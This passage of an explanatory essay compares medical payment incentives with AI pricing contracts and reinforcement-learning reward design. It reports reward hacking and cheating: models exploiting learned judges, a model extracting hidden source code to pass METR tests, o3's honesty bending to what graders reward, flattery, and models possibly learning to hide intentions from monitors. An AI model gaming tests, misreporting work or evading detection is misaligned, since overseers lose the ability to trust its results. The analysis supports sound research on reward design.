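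If the fixed sum is large enough, the provider earns more with the better model no matter when the customer leaves. An honest provider can still be unlucky, like the good surgeon with five deaths in 100 operations. If the customer leaves after a single task, a provider that used Opus has a 39 per cent chance of receiving nothing. A more lenient cut-off of 20 instead of 1 would keep this risk to at most 5 per cent, however long the customer stayed. But the customer would then have to offer a larger sum, because the cheaper model would also pass more often.

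Velasevic and colleagues tested the contracts on invented data and on the leaderboard's results, not on actual sales. They assume that quality can already be measured and that customers are powerful enough to set the terms. In practice, providers usually set the prices.

### Sharing the gains and fining mistakes

Xu and colleagues propose a contract called OutcomeShare, which adds the employee who uses the AI and approves its work. The provider and the employee each receive a share of the value of verified results. An employee who approves defective work may have to pay a fine, set so that

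probability of discovery × fine = damage from the defect

If a defect costs the firm $300 and the firm discovers one in four, the fine is $1,200, which gives the employee as much reason to check the work as the firm has. This differs from malpractice law, where the doctor who sells the treatment is liable for it, because the provider here earns nothing from a defect but pays no fine.

To estimate the effects, the researchers used language models to play both the employees and the agents. They told one group of employees to keep asking for more work and another to get a correct result cheaply. On software problems, the second group used 9,400 tokens per task, compared with 21,100 for the first, and solved about the same share (48.2 per cent against 48.8). But on the hardest problems, the second group's success rate was only 25.0 per cent, compared with 39.8 per cent for the first.

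Stopping early can save tokens or leave a fault uncorrected, as two attempts at similar problems show. In one, the agent's first solution was correct. The economical employee accepted it after 7,696 tokens, while the more demanding one asked for more tests and documentation and used 33,602 tokens without improving the result. In the other, the first solution was wrong. The economical employee accepted it after 4,456 tokens. The more demanding one used 30,901, but asked about compatibility with older code, which led the agent to correct the fault.

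The researchers then calculated what each party would earn in a week:

| Employees' instructions and contract | Correct results delivered | Defective results delivered | Provider's revenue | Firm's profit | Employee's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep asking for work; per-token billing | 9.8 | 15.6 | $2 | −$5,429 | $2,400 |
| Work economically; per-token billing | 38.3 | 61.3 | $3 | −$14,746 | $2,400 |
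| Work economically; OutcomeShare | 19.4 | 2.9 | $535 | $275 | $3,443 |

Under per-token billing, economical employees lose the firm more money because they deliver four times as much work at the same error rate. OutcomeShare makes the firm profitable by withholding almost all defective results and about half of the correct ones.

These figures depend on assumptions about the value of each task and on a hypothetical inspection that gives employees the probability that a result is correct. Even on those assumptions, the margin of error includes a loss for the firm. The simulation also doesn't show that payment changes behaviour, because the researchers told the employees how to behave. When they stated only the goal, without rules about when to continue or stop, the difference in efficiency was small and uncertain, and could have been zero. The fines in a separate behavioural test were only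 described in the instructions, and larger fines didn't consistently reduce defects.

### Which lessons from medicine apply?

The medical lessons that apply most directly to AI services depend only on what the seller controls and how the contract pays. Clemens and Gottlieb found that doctors provided more elective care when fees rose. An AI provider that profits on each token also gains from longer answers, and it can influence their length through how it designs its models. Misreporting tokens closely resembles upcoding. But unlike the medical studies, which measured what doctors and hospitals did, the research on AI pricing calculates what a self-interested provider could do.

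Payment by result should also encourage providers to pick easy tasks. This incentive is stronger because, as Bai and colleagues found, the problems that models fail to solve tend to use the most tokens. A provider paid by result would bear its highest costs on these problems and earn nothing from them. But providers may find such problems harder to avoid than surgeons find frail patients, since neither experts nor the models predicted costs well in that study.

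Other medical findings apply only by analogy. A company that only maximises profit lacks the discomfort and the income effect that doctors have in the McGuire–Pauly model, so a price cut would not lead it to pad answers more. Reputation and contract law may restrain it instead, but we can't judge how well from evidence about doctors' consciences. Equal margins would also be harder to achieve than for births, because a customer often can't tell which model wrote the answer.

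AI buyers can judge a provider's performance faster than health insurers can. Separating a surgeon's skill from luck can take years, whereas an AI provider can complete 1,000 small tasks in a day, and a customer can give the same task to several models. This makes payment by result more practical for AI than for surgery when checking is easy and reliable, as it can be for code with a good set of tests. This advantage is much smaller for a summary of a patient's medical records, where checking for omissions may mean reading the records again.

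## Should AI training reward each step or the final result?

AI developers face a similar choice when they train a model. In reinforcement learning, they let the model attempt many tasks, give each attempt a score called a reward, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An outcome reward scores only the final result, such as the answer to a maths problem, while a process reward scores each step towards it. Process rewards resemble fee-for-service and outcome rewards resemble pay for performance, but the comparison is limited because a training reward isn't income.

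### How a reward differs from a fee

A doctor can want a fee, plan for it and spend it, whereas a training reward is a number used to calculate changes to the model. The model can't spend it, and the rewards usually stop when training ends.

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the word "reward" misleads people into expecting AI systems to want reward. He suggests "cognition-updater" instead. In his example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the AI to do this, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The AI may later learn that the button exists, but training has never strengthened any attempt to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason why the AI would seize it.

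Turner limits his argument to one family of training algorithms, and says he had not analysed models that learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. This gap matters because language models are trained on a lot of text about rewards and graders. Turner argues that a reward strengthens the reasoning that preceded it. If a model gets a high score by reasoning about what the grader rewards, training would strengthen that reasoning too.

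According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, only one of which earns a reward, and its trainers sometimes change which one. If the network doesn't receive its past rewards as input, it can learn only a fixed habit, such as pulling the left lever. If it does receive them, it may learn to switch levers after a few failures, and can then do so without further training. The same algorithm can produce either network, but only the one that switches is pursuing reward.

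The best evidence on large models comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed the two preferences. The measure is

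grader gap = share of programs in the style when the grader prefers it − share when the other authority prefers it

If one copy uses the style in 70 per cent of programs and the other in 30 per cent, the gap is 40 points. Højmark and colleagues measured this gap at several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, and it grew as training went on. By the late stages, the model's honesty also depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded, for instance when finishing a task meant breaking a promise not to use a certain tool.

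The design resembles Lu's experiment with Chinese doctors, which varied whether the doctor could profit from a prescription. The o3 run included no safety training, so the results may not carry over to models that companies release. The results also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But they make it unsafe to assume that models never respond to rewards the way doctors respond to pay.

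### What happens to income effects and ethics?

Even a model that pursues rewards has no income effect in the doctor's sense, because it has no stock of earlier rewards that makes the next one less valuable. Many training methods also ignore the general level of reward. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, scored eight attempts at each problem and used the difference

attempt's reward − average reward of the other seven

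If three of the eight attempts are correct and each earns 1, a correct attempt gets 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 and a wrong one gets 0 − 3/7 = −0.43. Adding a bonus of 1 to all eight changes neither number. A developer therefore can't make a model less inclined to cheat by raising every reward equally, though Taiwan's insurer might have hoped that higher incomes would have a similar effect on its obstetricians.

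AI training also differs from medical payment because the rewards partly determine the model's equivalent of professional ethics. In the Ellis–McGuire model, a doctor already gives some weight, α, to the patient's benefit, and the insurer designs the payment around it. A doctor may therefore resist the incentives of a bad fee schedule, but a bad reward can remove an AI model's equivalent of α. If a grader gives high scores to flattering answers, for example, training strengthens flattery and weakens whatever tendency the model had to correct its users.

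When Scotland stopped paying family doctors for recorded checks, they recorded fewer of them, whereas a model keeps what it learned even when the rewards stop. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models learned to exploit loopholes in their training tasks and that some of these strategies carried over to other tasks in limited ways. In several cases, strategies learned through reinforcement learning persisted more than those copied from another model.

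### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison, on a language task, of feedback on each step and feedback on the final result. The researchers trained one model to imitate complete human solutions to school maths problems, and another using only whether its final answers were right. The models gave wrong answers about equally often (22.3 and 23.5 per cent). But among the correct answers, 11.4 per cent of the first model's contained a reasoning mistake, compared with 19.8 per cent of the second's. The people marking the steps often disagreed, so these last two figures are rough.

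In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day and the model has to calculate how many he uses in two days. The model wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got 12, which is correct. An outcome reward would give this solution full marks.

The researchers also trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict whether a solution's final answer would be right. Its predictions matched people's marks for the individual steps more often than they matched the final results (85 against 77 per cent). The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. When they trained the solver with this reward model instead of checking answers directly, the share of correct answers that contained reasoning mistakes fell from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent.

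An outcome reward can therefore teach a model something about good steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly rewards a model for correctly predicting whether a solution succeeds, so that it learns to check the steps. This should work where bad steps usually lead to bad results, as in maths. Uesato and colleagues warn that elsewhere a bad step can improve the result. For example, manipulating users may raise their reported satisfaction.

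Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) made a strong case for judging steps. People marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to harder maths problems, and the researchers trained a reward model on the marks. Given many solutions to each problem, the model picked a correct one 78.2 per cent of the time. On recent science and maths exams, it did so 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers.

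The method scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so adding steps did not raise the score. Five steps that are each 95 per cent likely to be right score 0.95⁵ = 0.77, while thirty such steps score 0.21. More importantly, Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the solver, so the solver could not learn what the judge would wrongly approve.

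### Why DeepSeek checked answers by rule

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained an early version of its reasoning model R1 using rules that checked whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the company's reasons for abandoning process rewards, which score each step. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether it is correct. If another model does the judging, the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the developers have to keep retraining the judge.

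Rule-based rewards also had drawbacks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the early version's text was hard to read and mixed languages. Nothing in the reward favoured readable text, so this looks like the neglect of unmeasured tasks that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it also used reward models for helpfulness and safety in the last stage of training, where no simple rule could check the answer.

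### When each step earns a reward

Suppose a developer gives a reward of 0.1 for each step that a judge approves and 1 for a correct answer. A correct five-step solution earns 5 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.5, while a wrong solution with thirty approved steps earns 3.0. Those thirty steps can restate the question or check the same sum repeatedly without saying anything false, like unnecessary check-ups for a healthy child. Even a model that can solve the problem in five steps earns more by taking thirty, for a total of 4.0.

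The developer could make the step reward smaller. To stop the wrong thirty-step solution from beating the correct one, the reward per step, s, must satisfy

30s < 1 + 5s, so s < 0.04

But if the model can write 300 steps, s has to be below about 0.0034, and the step rewards then give it very little guidance.

Cheng and colleagues found that adding up step rewards failed. They trained a judge on the step marks from Lightman's study and used its scores to train several small models. With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 rounds. By round 80, one model's average result on five maths tests had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent. The judge had scored remarks about how to approach a problem above incorrect attempts to solve it, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them, rather than simply padding its answers.

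They then made a solution's value depend on its worst step instead of the sum over all its steps. The table applies both rules to the worked example, assuming that the judge approves every step.

| Reward | Correct solution, 5 steps | Wrong solution, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step rewards, plus 1 if correct | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Lowest step reward, plus 1 if correct | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Correct answer only | 1.0 | 0 |

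Under the worst-step rule, training stayed stable for over 200 rounds and reached the same accuracy as outcome rewards in about 30 per cent as many rounds. But when Cheng and colleagues used only the judge's scores, the model eventually learned to write "Thank you" or nothing at all. The judge scored each line without seeing what came after it, so it approved a harmless first line even when no solution followed.

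*VeriGate* (2026) also argues against relying on learned judges as the main reward, because models can exploit the judges' consistent errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the judge with a program that checks whether each step has the required form. This is harder to game, but a step can have the right form and still be a bad idea. The same paper points out that for agents, which act as well as reason, it is often unclear whether an action was right until its results appear. A process reward for an agent may therefore still depend on outcomes.

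### When only the result earns a reward

Outcome rewards make padding worthless but can make cheating profitable. Suppose an agent writes software and earns 1 if its program passes the tests. Honest work passes 40 per cent of the time. A shortcut, such as copying the expected outputs into the program, passes 90 per cent of the time, and the developer catches it in the remaining 10 per cent. If a caught shortcut costs a penalty P, honest work has the higher average reward only when

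0.9 − 0.1 × P < 0.4, so P > 5

The penalty therefore has to be worth more than five successes. If the developer caught only one shortcut in a hundred and the pass rates stayed the same, the penalty would have to be worth more than 50.

The larger the penalty, the more a false accusation lowers the reward for honest work. With P = 6, honest work averages 0.40 and the shortcut 0.30. But if the check also wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest attempts, honest work falls to 0.28 and the shortcut is better again. Penalties can also train the model to use shortcuts the developer failed to notice, because those still earn rewards.

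METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, showed how much can depend on catching shortcuts. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on how METR counted cheating:

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
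| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

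The model cheated during tests rather than training, so the results don't establish why it cheated. But a developer who used the same scores as rewards and missed the cheating would have strengthened it. METR also warns that if future models show fewer problems, they may have learned to avoid detection. For that reason, it approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models on the content of their written reasoning, since such training would create an incentive to hide their intentions.

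A simpler problem is guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model should always guess, since even a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 on average. Deducting 1 for each wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile only above 50 per cent confidence, and deducting 3 raises the threshold to 75 per cent.

A system can make far fewer errors if it declines to answer when unsure. When Uesato and colleagues withheld the 30 per cent of answers that their reward model scored lowest, the error rate among the rest fell from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent. Withholding answers helped less with a model trained only on final answers, possibly because its reasoning gave fewer clues to whether the answer was right.

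### Combining the two

Like an insurer that pays a lump sum plus part of the costs, a developer can combine rewards whose faults differ. Cheng and colleagues added checked answers for 800 of their 8,000 problems and kept the judge's step scores for all of them. This prevented the collapse into "Thank you" and gave the best average results:

| Model | Step scores only | Checked answers only | Step scores plus 10% checked answers |
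|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Almost all of the five-point lead for the largest maths model comes from one of the five tests, where the combination scored 82.5 per cent and the other two methods scored 60. On the other four tests, the three methods were within a point of each other on average. The gains of two to three points for the other models are therefore a more reasonable guide to how much the combination helps. (The average of 49.3 seems to be an error, since the five scores behind it average 48.3.)

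The mixture can also fail. When the researchers doubled the weight on step scores, the Qwen2.5-7B model began producing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. These solutions passed the answer check, the judge didn't penalize the repetition, and training collapsed within five rounds.

Another design has a judge rate each action before its consequences occur, and adds no reward for what happens later. Suppose an assistant could steer users towards requests that are easy to satisfy. An outcome reward would reinforce this steering if it raised the next month's satisfaction scores. If the reward depends only on the judge's rating of each action, those later scores can't reinforce the steering. Uesato and colleagues make this argument for process feedback but did not test it.

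The approach gives up good strategies that the judge doesn't recognise. A developer can train a model to design computer chips by measuring how much power the chips use, but the judge would have to understand chip design to approve each decision. The protection also depends on the judge ignoring results. If a judge starts approving whatever led to high satisfaction last month, the incentive to steer users returns. A model can also still gain from any action that deceives the judge immediately.

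Before relying on any such scheme, a developer or customer would want to know whether the agent responds to it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes measuring this for agents already in use. It counts a promised bonus as an incentive only if changing the bonus changes what the agent does. In 240 runs with two language models, motivational wording in the instructions had no detectable effect on success. A policy that gave agents more computing resources for difficult tasks raised the success rate on the hardest kind from 60 to 100 per cent, at almost five times the cost.

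That improvement does not show that the agents were motivated, because more computing would help even an agent indifferent to every incentive. Su separates the effect of extra resources from those of checking results and expecting future work, but tested the full scheme only in a simulation that assumed agents respond to incentives. Højmark and colleagues' method is more informative about motives, since their two copies differed only in what they believed the grader and the other authority preferred. Højmark and colleagues also expected models to distrust claims in their instructions, and such distrust could explain why Su's wording had no effect.

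### When the judge can't assess the steps or the result

Suppose a hospital wants a model that summarises 2,000 pages of medical records, and the graders have ten minutes for each summary. They can't follow how the model chose what to include, and they won't notice most omissions. They will give high scores to clear and confident summaries, so training will make the summaries clearer and more confident, whether or not they are complete.

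This is close to supplier-induced demand, because the graders know too little to recognise a convincing but bad answer. But under McGuire's definition, the doctor must act against his own view of what is best for the patient. A model could learn to write persuasive summaries without any internal sign that they leave something out. It would then be more like the obstetrician who sincerely but wrongly believes that most slow labours call for surgery.

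The developer could stop rewarding such work, much as an employer might pay a fixed wage when the important task can't be measured. The model would then learn by imitating summaries by careful doctors, which leaves no score to exploit but limits the model to roughly what those doctors can do. Alternatively, the developer could reward only tasks with checkable answers and hope that good habits carry over, though DeepSeek's unreadable text is a reason to doubt that they always will.

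The remaining option is to improve the judging. Uesato and colleagues suggest giving human judges more training, experts to consult or help from AI systems. An expert could also spend a full day on each of a small random sample of summaries. Cheng and colleagues found that checking a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable, which offers some hope for sampling. But their checks compared a number with a known answer. Even an expert will miss things in 2,000 pages, so training could still reward the omissions that experts tend to overlook.
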